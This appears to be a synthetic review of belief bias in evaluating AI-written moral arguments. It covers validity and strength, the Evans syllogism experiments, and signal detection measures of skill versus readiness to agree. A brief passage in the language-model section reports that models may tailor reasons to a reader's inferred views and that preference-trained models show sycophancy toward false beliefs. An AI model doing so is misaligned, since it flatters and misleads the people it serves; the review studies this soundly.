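# Belief bias and prior agreement when people evaluate AI-generated moral arguments

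## What a rating of an argument can mean

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A person who shows it accepts a poor argument for a view they hold and finds fault with a good argument for a view they reject. Psychologists were reporting evidence of this by the 1920s, and for a long time they studied it mostly with short logic puzzles. It is now also a practical problem for researchers who study moral arguments written by AI, because they often ask readers to rate the arguments to learn how good they are or how well people judge them.

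A rating is usually one number, but the reader who gives it may be answering any of at least five questions: whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, whether the reasons are also true, how much weight they carry, whether reading them changed the reader's view, and whether the conclusion is right. One reader can answer these differently for the same argument. Unless researchers separate these questions, they can easily miss belief bias or see it where there is none.

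### Five questions about one argument

Philosophers use the word "argument" for a set of statements in which some, the premises, support another, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism*, a survey of the debate over whether eating meat is wrong, sets out several. A short one in the same spirit runs:

> Premise 1. It is wrong to cause animals pain in raising them for food when other food is readily available.
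>
> Premise 2. Industrial farms cause animals pain in raising them for food, and other food is readily available.
>
> Conclusion. It is wrong to eat meat from industrial farms.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can be absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that if every toaster is golden, and every golden thing can travel through time, then every toaster can travel through time. An invalid argument is harder to spot when its premises and conclusion are all true. One example is the argument that John Paul II was a pope because popes live at the Vatican and he lived there. It is invalid because other people live at the Vatican too.

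The argument about meat is invalid as it stands. Its premises are about producing meat and its conclusion is about eating it, so someone could accept both premises and still hold that eating what others have wrongly produced is sometimes permissible. Adding a third premise, that it is wrong to eat wrongly produced food, would make the argument valid.

A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so a reader who finds a flaw in the argument about meat has not shown that eating meat is fine.

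Most everyday arguments aim at less than proof, so they are better judged by their strength, which is how much support the premises give the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains strength by considering all the possible situations in which the premises are true. The conclusion is also true in every one of those situations if the argument is valid, and in a large proportion of them if it is strong. An argument can be valid or strong even if its premises are false. The argument about meat has some strength even without its third premise, because if producing something is wrong, that is at least some reason to think consuming it is wrong.

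Probability theory offers a way to put a number on this. Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, use the ratio

x = P(A | not B) / P(A | B),

where A stands for the argument's premises and B for its conclusion. The top half is the probability that the premises are true if the conclusion is false, and the bottom half is the probability that they are true if the conclusion is true. When x equals 1 the premises have no bearing on the conclusion, and the closer x comes to 0 the more they support it. A reader who gave the conclusion a probability of b beforehand, and who then comes to accept the premises, should move to b / (b + x(1 − b)).

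Suppose x is one quarter. A reader who started at 20 percent should end at 50 percent, and a reader who started at 80 percent should end at about 94 percent. They still disagree about the conclusion. The argument is equally strong for both, but it moves the doubtful reader by 30 points and the reader who already agreed by only about 14.

An argument is persuasive if it changes what a reader believes, so persuasiveness depends on the audience. An argument can also be persuasive without being good, since people sometimes change their minds because of an author's tone or reputation, or because of a fallacy that looks like good reasoning.

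Finally, agreement is acceptance of the conclusion. It is not a judgment of the argument, since a reader could report it without reading the premises.

Two imaginary readers of the original two-premise argument are both careful, and both think its premises are true. They might answer as follows.

| Question | A vegetarian of ten years | A regular meat-eater |
|---|---|---|
| Is it valid? | No, nothing connects producing meat with eating it | No, for the same reason |
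| Is it sound? | No, because it is invalid, though both premises are true | No, because it is invalid, though both premises are true |
| Is it strong? | Fairly | Fairly |
| Did it persuade you? | No, I thought so already | A little, I am less sure than I was |
| Do you agree with the conclusion? | Completely | On balance, no |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the vegetarian could honestly rate this argument 1 for validity, 5 for strength or 7 for its conclusion, and none of these ratings would be mistaken. A researcher who asked only "How good is this argument?" could not tell which of the three the vegetarian had rated.

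### Belief bias and prior agreement

The classic description of belief bias concerns validity. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) set out to test the claim that people tend to endorse arguments whose conclusions they believe and reject arguments whose conclusions they disbelieve, whether or not the arguments are valid. Their instructions told people to treat the information in front of them as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. This makes the actual truth of the premises and conclusion irrelevant to the task, so if belief still affects people's answers, they have answered a different question from the one they were asked.

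Readers can make the same substitution when they rate strength, and belief bias in the broad sense covers both kinds of judgment. Researchers also use several related terms for it. Baccini and Hartmann use "myside bias" when people's prior beliefs influence the arguments they produce or evaluate, and they reserve "confirmation bias" for its older meaning, a bias in how people test hypotheses. Other writers use the terms interchangeably.

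Prior agreement is how far a reader accepted the conclusion before reading the argument. Researchers ask about it first because the argument may change the reader's opinion, and a later question would measure persuasion as well as prior agreement. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth, Echterbeck and colleagues, 2025), people rate a political claim on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. Later they read an argument that ends in that claim and rate how well the evidence supports it.

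Prior agreement is a fact about a reader, whereas belief bias is an influence on the reader's judgments, and one can exist without the other. The vegetarian in the table agrees completely with the conclusion but still calls the argument invalid. A high rating from a reader who agrees is not evidence of bias by itself, since the argument may be good. To detect bias, researchers have to compare ratings of the same argument from people who disagree about its conclusion, or ratings of arguments that have the same form but more and less believable conclusions. They also have to separate a reader's skill at judging arguments from a tendency to rate every argument generously, which they can do using signal detection theory.

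Letting prior agreement affect a rating is clearly a mistake when the reader is judging whether an argument is valid, because whether the conclusion follows does not depend on whether the reader believes it. It is less clearly a mistake when the reader is judging the argument's strength. Deans-Browne and colleagues point out that under some accounts of rational belief, we should expect prior beliefs to affect how good an argument seems.

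### Why moral arguments are a hard case

A psychologist who writes a logic puzzle knows the right answer, because validity depends on the puzzle's form and the psychologist chose that form. Someone who writes an argument about the boiling point of water can check its conclusion. Moral questions seldom have an answer that everyone accepts, even among experts. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reported a 2020 survey that asked professional philosophers about eating animals. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,764 of them gave a view. About 48 percent accepted or leaned toward the position that eating both meat and other animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, 26 percent favored vegetarianism, 18 percent favored veganism, and 13 percent gave another answer (respondents could endorse more than one).

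The same philosophers disagree about the general theories that might settle such questions. About 32 percent leaned toward deontology, which puts duties first, 31 percent toward consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and 37 percent toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Large majorities did agree on some moral questions, with 82 percent considering abortion in the first trimester permissible and 75 percent considering capital punishment impermissible. But majority agreement doesn't establish that an answer is correct, so a study that scored readers against the majority view would measure whether they agree with philosophers.

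The premises raise the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vegetarianism, nobody in the current philosophical literature disputes that industrial farms make animals suffer, so the factual half of the argument about meat is fairly safe, but Premise 1 is not. Some philosophers hold that animals lack moral status and that hurting them is not wrong in itself. Their critics reply that this view implies there is nothing wrong with beating a pet if no human is worse off for it. Others argue that industrial farming could increase total happiness because it creates vast numbers of animals that would otherwise never have lived.

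The missing third premise is even more troublesome. One defense of it is that buying meat causes more production, but some philosophers answer that the food system is so large that one person's burger changes nothing. Eating at a restaurant that keeps its chef captive seems wrong even if the owner would run it the same way with no customers, so that eating there causes no further harm. That may be because it is wrong to benefit from wrongdoing, but two people who meet in a support group after a bombing and fall in love also benefit from wrongdoing, and no one would blame them. A reader could follow all of this carefully and either accept or reject the premise.

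Everyday moral arguments also leave premises unstated, which makes it less clear whether they are valid. One objection to the philosopher James Rachels's argument for vegetarianism is that a duty to stop eating meat does not follow logically from the cruelty of meat production. Rachels called this complaint "feeble". The encyclopedia's entry calls it clearly correct, but allows that Rachels had further premises in mind and thought them obvious. Two readers can disagree about whether an argument is valid because only one of them has filled in the missing premise. A reader who already accepts the conclusion seems likely to fill it in more readily. If so, prior agreement can change a verdict on validity without any error in logic, because it changes which argument the reader is judging.

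Most readers already have a settled opinion about meat, abortion or punishment, and many regard it as part of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument describes research suggesting that arguments do little to change such convictions, and notes that the research has critics. Whether or not that research is right, prior agreement on moral topics varies widely between readers and is often near one end of the scale.

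A researcher can still introduce a flaw on purpose. Whether a conclusion follows from fully stated premises is as definite for moral arguments as for any others, so a researcher can write one complete version of the argument about meat and another with a step missing, and know which is flawed. Readers will bring their opinions about meat to both versions.

### Language models as authors of moral arguments

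A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, partly by asking people which of several answers they prefer and adjusting the model to give answers like those. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models.

Two abilities of language models bear on belief bias. First, a model can write a fluent argument for almost any conclusion. Someone can ask for the case against industrial farming and then the case for it, and get competent prose both times, so fluency is very weak evidence that the reasoning holds. Second, a model can learn or infer what its reader thinks. Sometimes the user says so, and often the wording of a question reveals it. For example, a person who asks how to talk a brother out of eating meat has shown which conclusion would be welcome.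 The model can then choose its reasons, or the conclusion itself, to suit that reader. According to *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), a paper on confirmation bias in language models, models trained on human preferences often go along with a user's beliefs even when these are false, which researchers call sycophancy.

This leaves three questions. First, how much does prior agreement affect people's ratings, after accounting for real differences in argument quality? Second, how much does this effect distort tests of whether readers can tell sound AI-written moral arguments from unsound ones? A reader who merely endorses welcome conclusions may look like a good or a poor judge, depending on which conclusions the researchers attached to the flawed arguments. Third, do AI systems that fit their reasons or conclusions to the reader gain an advantage from the effect, whether or not anyone intended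 them to?

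## How a believable conclusion changes judgments of validity: the syllogism experiments

Much of what psychologists know about belief bias comes from experiments with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories of things. Researchers know whether each syllogism is valid, so they can measure how much people's beliefs distort their judgments of validity.

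### The task

A participant reads the premises and the conclusion and, taking the premises as true, decides whether the conclusion follows. The researcher varies two things separately, the validity of the argument and the believability of its conclusion, which makes four kinds of item. Evans and colleagues got all four out of the same few words. Their items on smoking used two pairs of premises and two conclusions:

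| Premises | Believable conclusion: some addictive things are not cigarettes | Unbelievable conclusion: some cigarettes are not addictive |
|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Valid | Invalid |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Invalid | Valid |

The argument in the top row is valid. If some addictive things are cheap and no cigarettes are, those cheap addictive things cannot be cigarettes. The believable conclusion in the bottom row is also true in real life, but its premises don't establish it. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, and cheap cigarettes existed but were not addictive, both premises would be true and the conclusion would be false.

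Someone who judged only by logic would accept the two valid arguments, and someone who judged only by belief would accept the arguments in the believable column. They would agree about the top row and disagree about the bottom row, so belief bias shows in the bottom row.

### The 1983 experiments

Many earlier studies had reported belief bias, but their results could be explained in other ways. The psychologist Russell Revlin and his colleagues argued that people often misread premises, for example by taking "All A are B" to mean that all B are also A, and then reason correctly from the misreading. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises of the form "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which mean the same thing when A and B are swapped. People may also favor conclusions worded like the premises. Every conclusion in the experiments had the form "Some A are not B", so this preference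 could not favor one kind of item over another. A separate group of 32 people rated how believable the conclusions were. The believable ones scored near the top of a seven-point scale. The unbelievable ones averaged about a point below the middle, so they were only mildly unbelievable.

In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each judged four arguments, one of each kind and each on a different topic. The researchers buried the premises in passages of about 80 words that read like news articles. In a passage on guard dogs, one premise was that no highly trained dogs are vicious, and another, a few sentences later, was that some police dogs are vicious. Students had to decide whether it followed that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. This conclusion does not follow from the premises. Two further experiments used 64 and 32 students. The table gives the percentage of arguments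 that students accepted as valid.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid and valid arguments equally often when the conclusion was believable. When logic and belief conflicted, they were right 27 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Logic still had an effect when the conclusion was unbelievable, as students then accepted far more valid than invalid arguments.

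Belief also affected judgments of invalid arguments more than judgments of valid ones. In the first experiment, believability raised acceptance of valid arguments by 46 points and of invalid arguments by 84. The increases were 24 and 53 points in the second experiment, and 38 and 61 in the third, where the difference between the two increases fell just short of statistical significance. Psychologists call this pattern the belief-by-logic interaction. Most theories of belief bias are meant to explain it, though psychologists dispute whether it is partly an artifact of how they measure reasoning.

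The later experiments also tested other explanations. One was that the prose had distracted students from the premises, so one group of 16 in the second experiment saw the premises without a passage. They accepted 44 percent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 63 to 75 percent in the three groups that read passages. The difference was not significant with groups that small, and all four groups showed clear belief bias. Another possible explanation was that students had not understood that "follows" meant "must be true". The instructions in the third experiment therefore said to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed logically, and repeated this at the end, but the bias remained.

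Many of the students thought aloud as they worked. On about a quarter of the problems, they discussed the premises before the conclusion. When they did this on a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, they sided with belief 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent when they discussed the conclusion without mentioning a premise. The third experiment gave each student two problems in which logic and belief conflicted, and accepting one argument did not predict accepting the other. The conflict therefore seems to have been within each person, rather than between logical students and illogical ones.

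### Why belief matters more when the argument is invalid

Evans and colleagues considered whether readers accept conclusions they believe without checking the logic, and check it only when they don't believe the conclusion, an idea known as selective scrutiny. If so, validity should make no difference when the conclusion is believable. It made no difference in the first experiment, but in the other two, students accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions about 20 to 25 percentage points more often than invalid ones, so they were doing some checking. Selective scrutiny also implies that readers should turn to the premises more often when a conclusion is unbelievable. The think-aloud records showed a shift in that direction of only four or five points, too small to account for the interaction between belief and validity.

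Another possibility is that people misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means, which psychologists call misinterpreted necessity. Brand, Riesterer and Ragni (2021), in *Unifying Models for Belief and Syllogistic Reasoning*, describe this as a series of decisions. The reader rejects a conclusion if the premises rule it out, accepts it if they guarantee it, and goes by belief if they leave it open. The premises left open all the invalid conclusions in the 1983 experiments, so this account explains why belief had so much influence on how people judged them. It explains the results for valid arguments less well, because belief should not have mattered there at all unless many students failed to see that the conclusion followed.

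Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) tested the two explanations against each other in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. They used only determinate syllogisms, in which the premises either guarantee the conclusion or rule it out. For example, if no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, it cannot be true that all addictive things are cigarettes. Selective scrutiny predicts that the interaction will remain, because readers who accept believable conclusions without checking them should do so here too. Misinterpreted necessity predicts that it will disappear, because belief should affect judgments only when the premises leave the conclusion undecided. The interaction disappeared, as misinterpreted necessity predicts.

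Newstead and colleagues saw that a third theory, mental models, could explain this equally well. According to this theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds in it. A careful reasoner then looks for other situations that fit the premises. In the invalid smoking argument, the first situation that comes to mind probably contains some expensive addictive things that are not cigarettes, so the conclusion holds. Readers will notice the flaw only if they go on to imagine a situation where nothing but cigarettes is addictive. On this theory, they stop at the first situation if the conclusion is believable and keep looking if it is not. When the premises rule the conclusion out, it fails in the first situation, so readers miss nothing by stopping there. Three further experiments by Newstead and colleagues supported mental models over misinterpreted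 necessity.

If belief bias came from misunderstanding the task, explaining the task better should reduce the bias, but the evidence is mixed. Barston (1986), in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*, taught participants at length what logical necessity means, and the interaction between validity and believability remained. Her results fitted selective scrutiny better. Newstead and colleagues had more success with instructions of this kind, but when the experiments in *Debiasing by instruction* repeated their procedure exactly, believable conclusions still had a significant advantage. Misunderstanding may contribute to belief bias, but it seems unlikely to be the whole cause.

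### Fast belief and slow logic

Most recent accounts of belief bias are dual-process theories. They hold that people react quickly and automatically based on what they already believe, and that they can also reason step by step, which is slow and uses working memory, the limited information people can hold in mind while they think. On these accounts, belief bias occurs when people answer from the quick reaction.

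This predicts that time pressure should disrupt slow reasoning more than the quick reaction. In 2005 Evans and Curtis-Holmes required some participants to answer within 10 seconds, and belief bias rose substantially while correct answers fell substantially. The simplest version of mental model theory has trouble explaining the increase in bias. If people merely ran out of time to look for counterexamples, they would accept more unbelievable conclusions, which would make belief bias smaller. Belief therefore seems to influence answers directly, and not only by affecting the search for counterexamples.

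Making the problem harder has a similar effect. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 48 undergraduates 16 syllogisms, half with their terms in an order that people find hard to combine. The gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions was 20 points for the easier order and 32 for the harder one. Selective scrutiny does not predict this, because on that account difficulty should only add random mistakes on the conclusions that people check. Quayle and Ball (2000), in *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, had already proposed that people fall back on belief when a problem overloads their working memory.

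Stupple and Ball also measured how long participants spent on each premise and conclusion, using a computer that hid each one until the participant clicked on it. Believability by itself had no detectable effect on the time spent on the premises, whereas people should have spent longer on the premises behind unbelievable conclusions if those were the only conclusions they scrutinized. People did spend longer on the premises when logic and belief supported different answers, although for invalid arguments alone this difference was not statistically reliable. Stupple and Ball concluded that logical and belief-based processes probably run in parallel, and that people need extra time when the results conflict.

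Three years later Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011), in *When logic and belief collide*, interpreted response times differently. They tested the selective processing model, in which belief supplies a default answer and also steers any reasoning that follows. A reader who believes the conclusion looks for a situation that fits it, while a reader who doesn't looks for a counterexample. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Is Logical Isn't Always True*, a summary of this research, the least logical participants answered quickly and took equally long on every kind of problem. The most logical ones slowed down significantly for invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where a reader has to look for a flaw in the argument even though its conclusion seems fine.

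The idea that belief is fast and logic is slow is too simple. In the experiments of *Logic, beliefs, and instruction*, people judged either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Validity interfered with judgments of believability more than believability interfered with judgments of validity, the opposite of what we would expect if logic were slow. Some of that interference may come from wording. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* included imitation arguments that shared surface cues with valid or invalid arguments but not their logic. These cues alone affected judgments of believability about three-quarters as much as real validity did.

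Researchers have not settled on one of these explanations. Brand and colleagues tried to predict the individual answers of 993 people in 22 earlier studies. Formal logic alone predicted 63 percent of them. Adding selective scrutiny raised that to 67 percent, and adding misinterpreted necessity instead gave almost the same result, 68 percent. Choosing the account that best fit each person after the fact raised it to 71 percent. These studies used only a few kinds of syllogism, so they are a weak test of which explanation is right, but they give good evidence that a model of the reader needs to include belief.

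### From syllogisms to moral prose

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, point out that the syllogism task has a very clear logical standard and involves beliefs of no particular importance to the reader. Moral arguments seldom have either feature. Belief bias occurs even with beliefs like "all roses are flowers," which don't affect anyone's sense of who they are, so it doesn't require any wish to defend a position. Psychologists have also written syllogisms on political subjects, where people do have positions to defend.

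In the syllogism experiments, nearly everyone finds the same conclusions believable, so a researcher can change the conclusion and keep the same readers. Readers can disagree strongly about the conclusion of a moral argument, so the researcher often has to compare different people, who may also differ in other ways.

Ordinary readers are also not told to assume that the premises are true. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. For example, the premises "no addictive things are cheap" and "some cigarettes are cheap" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive. If all cigarettes are in fact addictive, one of those premises is false. Outside the laboratory, a reader who is sure that the conclusion is false can sensibly doubt a premise, but in the experiment the same reasoning leads to a wrong answer. Moral prose also mostly calls for judging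 how strong an argument is, which the syllogism task leaves out.

The percentages in the table do not estimate how far prior agreement sways people who read moral arguments. But the conditions that made belief bias worse in the laboratory seem common outside it, since people often read online in a hurry and the logic of a long argument can be hard to follow. It also matters that they are reading someone else's argument. In *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Morley, Evans and Handley (2004) found belief bias when people judged a conclusion they were given, but not when they had to draw their own from the premises.

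## Separating skill at judging arguments from readiness to agree

In the classic syllogism experiments, students were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, and many psychologists concluded that people reason better about claims they doubt. But the percentages behind this conclusion reflect both readers' skill at judging arguments and their readiness to accept arguments of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception and memory, measures the two separately.

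### Hits, false alarms and the bar

Suppose a reader judges a hundred valid arguments and a hundred invalid ones. The hit rate, H, is the share of valid arguments the reader accepts, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of invalid ones the reader accepts. Neither rate measures skill on its own, because a reader who accepts every argument has a hit rate of 100 percent without distinguishing valid arguments from invalid ones.

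According to the theory, each argument gives the reader an impression of strength. The theory assumes that these impressions follow a bell curve for valid arguments, with most near the average and few far from it. Impressions of invalid arguments follow another bell curve, with a lower average if the reader has any skill at judging arguments. The two curves overlap, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The reader sets a threshold, called the criterion, and accepts every argument that seems stronger than that.

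Skill is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and readiness to accept is the position of the bar. Lowering the bar raises both hits and false alarms but does not move the curves farther apart.

Researchers cannot see the curves, but they can work back to them from the two rates. They use a function, z, that turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of a curve's spread). Half of a bell curve lies on each side of its center, so z(50%) is 0. z(69%) is about 0.5, z(84%) about 1 and z(93%) about 1.5. Percentages below 50 mirror those above it, so z(31%) is about −0.5. The two measures are then

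d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The measure d', pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centers and measures discrimination. A reader with a d' of 0 cannot tell the two kinds of argument apart. The measure c is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between the centers and measures response bias. A reader with a c of 0 wrongly accepts as often as they wrongly reject. A negative c means the reader accepts readily, and a positive c means they accept reluctantly.

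### Equal skill, unequal gaps

Imagine readers who judge some arguments for conclusions they welcome and some for conclusions they don't, with these results:

| Conclusion | Valid accepted (H) | Invalid accepted (F) | Gap | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 93% | 69% | 24 points | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Unwelcome | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

d' is 1 in both rows, so these readers distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they like the conclusion. Only their threshold for accepting an argument differs, and it is one standard deviation lower for welcome conclusions. This difference makes the gap in acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments much larger for conclusions they dislike.

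The gap shrinks because a bell curve is thick in the middle and thin at the edges. Lowering the bar by one unit lets in another 38 percent of the invalid arguments, many of which were just below it, but only another 24 percent of the valid ones, most of which had already passed. If readers lowered the bar far enough, they would accept everything, and the gap would be zero however skilled they were.

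Rotello and Heit (2014) showed in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* that percent correct has a similar flaw. Neuroscientists often compare problems on which logic and belief support the same answer with problems on which they conflict. People score better when logic and belief agree, and researchers have taken this as a sign of two competing systems in the brain. Rotello and Heit proved with algebra that the two scores can be equal only if people accept believable and unbelievable conclusions equally often. The imaginary readers above would score 81 percent when logic and belief agree and 50 percent when they conflict, even though their ability to tell valid from invalid arguments stays the same.

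### The claim that belief bias is only response bias

In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that this had happened in the belief bias experiments. Rotello and Heit give the acceptance rates from two of their studies. In one, the conclusions were believable or unbelievable. In the other, the syllogisms were abstract, so nobody could believe or disbelieve their content. The researchers told one group that 85 percent of the arguments were valid and another group that 15 percent were, though half were valid for both groups.

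| Condition | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusions | 86% | 61% | 25 points |
| Unbelievable conclusions | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Told that 85% were valid | 79% | 67% | 12 points |
| Told that 15% were valid | 55% | 31% | 24 points |

The first two rows closely resemble the invented example. The formulas give a d' of 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, while c moves from −0.68 to 0. The last two rows are harder for the traditional view to explain, because telling people how many arguments were valid was enough to halve the gap, with no beliefs involved. If a larger gap meant better reasoning, telling people to expect bad arguments would have to make them reason better.

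Comparing gaps also assumes that when people become readier to accept arguments, hits and false alarms rise by the same number of points. Results from equally skilled readers would then lie on a straight line on a graph of hits against false alarms. Signal detection theory instead predicts a curve that bows toward the upper left corner, where hits are high and false alarms low. The line or curve is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and it lies closer to that corner when readers discriminate better.

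Drawing an ROC takes several points from the same people, so Dube and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each judgment. Each confidence level serves as a different threshold for counting an argument as judged valid. The strictest threshold counts only the arguments a person was very sure were valid, which gives few hits and very few false alarms. The next threshold adds the arguments the person was moderately sure were valid, and so on. A six-step scale gives five points.

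The curves were bowed, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on practically the same curve, with the believable ones farther along it. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes how willing people are to say "valid" but not how well they distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. This conclusion contradicted nearly every theory of belief bias.

### Two objections

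Karl Christoph Klauer had already criticized the use of raw gaps in 2000, but he preferred a different model, in which a reader either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. His experiments suggested that belief affects both the detecting and the guessing. Dube and colleagues rejected this model because it predicts straight lines. In 2011, Klauer and David Kellen replied that a modified version can produce curves, that it fitted the data better than the signal detection model did, and that it still implied that belief affects reasoning. Dube and colleagues answered with simulations indicating that the modified model fitted better only because it was flexible enough to fit more kinds of data. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) reviews this exchange.

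The other objection is that a change in c can be interpreted in two ways. In the invented example, readers may lower their threshold for accepting an argument by one unit when they welcome its conclusion. Or the threshold may stay the same, and a welcome conclusion may make every argument for it, valid or invalid, seem one unit stronger. The acceptance rates would be the same either way. The difference matters for theories of belief bias because belief affects the decision in the first case and how the argument looks to the reader in the second.

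In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to determine whether believable conclusions make arguments seem stronger or lower the bar people set for accepting them. Research on memory suggests that people often don't move their bar from one question to the next, as they would have to in a test that mixes believable and unbelievable conclusions. So the researchers gave one group of 40 students only believable conclusions and another group of 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief made all the arguments seem stronger, each group would set its bar to suit the arguments it saw, and both would accept the same share. The first group accepted 82 percent of valid and 58 percent of invalid arguments, and the second accepted 75 and 34 percent. A model in which both groups were equally good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones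 fitted the results as well as a model that let this ability vary, while a model with the same bar for both groups fitted much worse.

Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief most likely changes how strong an argument must seem before people accept it as valid. But their reasoning assumes that readers set this standard based on the arguments in front of them. People who arrive with a fixed idea of how strong a valid argument should seem would accept believable arguments more often under either explanation, so the experiment favors a change in standard without ruling out the alternative.

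### When belief does affect discrimination

Other experiments found that belief sometimes changes discrimination too. In *The SDT model of belief bias* (2013), Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones.

Another way to separate skill from readiness to agree is to show people two syllogisms and ask which is valid, because someone inclined to accept everything still has to choose one. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, belief bias disappeared when people could see both syllogisms at once. When they could view only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate about unbelievable conclusions. Whether belief affects people's reasoning may therefore depend on how they have to work through the arguments.

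Trippas and colleagues (2014) gave researchers a way to measure both effects for each participant. Their method also addressed a weakness of d', which assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in how strong they seem. Suppose valid arguments seem one unit stronger on average, but impressions of them are 1.5 times as spread out. A reader with a low bar for accepting arguments might accept 84 percent of valid and 69 percent of invalid ones, for a d' of 0.5. With a bar one unit higher, the same reader would accept 63 and 31 percent, for a d' of 0.83. The reader would appear to reason better under the stricter bar even though their skill had not changed, and d' was supposed to prevent this confusion of skill with readiness to agree.

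The remedy is a measure called d_a, which allows for unequal spreads:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread for invalid arguments divided by the spread for valid ones, which researchers estimate from the confidence ratings. In the example s is two-thirds, and d_a is 0.78 for both bars. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. Similarly, c_a replaces c as the measure of the bar. Trippas and colleagues built three indices from d_a and c_a. Overall d_a shows how well a person discriminates valid from invalid arguments. Subtracting c_a for believable conclusions from c_a for unbelievable ones shows how far belief shifts the person's readiness to accept. The same subtraction with d_a shows how far belief shifts discrimination.

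In one study, 76 students each judged 64 syllogisms, half of the students in an easy font and half in a pale, slanted one that was hard to read. Across all students, the response criterion c_a was −0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.14 for unbelievable ones, a shift of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The effect on discrimination was smaller but statistically significant, with d_a at 0.57 for believable conclusions and 0.76 for unbelievable ones.

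The averages hid a difference between students who scored higher and lower on a test of abstract reasoning. With the easy font, the higher scorers' discrimination (d_a) was 1.00 for believable conclusions and 1.48 for unbelievable ones, while the lower scorers' was 0.56 and 0.60. Over both fonts, belief shifted the lower scorers' threshold for accepting an argument about two and a half times as far as the higher scorers'. The hard font lowered discrimination overall and removed the higher scorers' advantage on unbelievable conclusions. Trippas and colleagues suggested that a harder task uses up the resources that careful readers would otherwise devote to checking arguments they doubt.

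### The 2018 meta-analysis

In 2018 Trippas, Dube, Kellen and colleagues pooled the raw answers of 993 people from 22 studies. As far as they knew, these were all the studies of belief bias in syllogisms that had collected confidence ratings and kept the individual answers. They asked whether d' is an adequate measure of how well people tell valid syllogisms from invalid ones, and whether believability changes that ability.

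Earlier researchers had usually pooled everyone's answers before drawing the curves, because each person judged few arguments. Trippas and colleagues showed how this misleads. Suppose two readers both have a d' of 1. The stricter one accepts 31 percent of valid and 7 percent of invalid arguments, and the more lenient one accepts 84 and 50 percent. Their average rates are 57 and 28 percent, which gives a d' of only 0.76. If readers differ more in strictness for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling can create a difference in discrimination between the two kinds of conclusion that no individual has. Pooling people of unequal skill also makes the impressions of valid arguments look more spread out than they are for any one person.

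The team therefore used a hierarchical model, which estimates separate values for each person, each form of syllogism and each study, and assumes that the values in each group cluster around an average. The estimates for a person who gave few answers then depend partly on what is typical of the others. The model was also Bayesian, meaning that it started from a wide range of possible values and used the data to narrow it.

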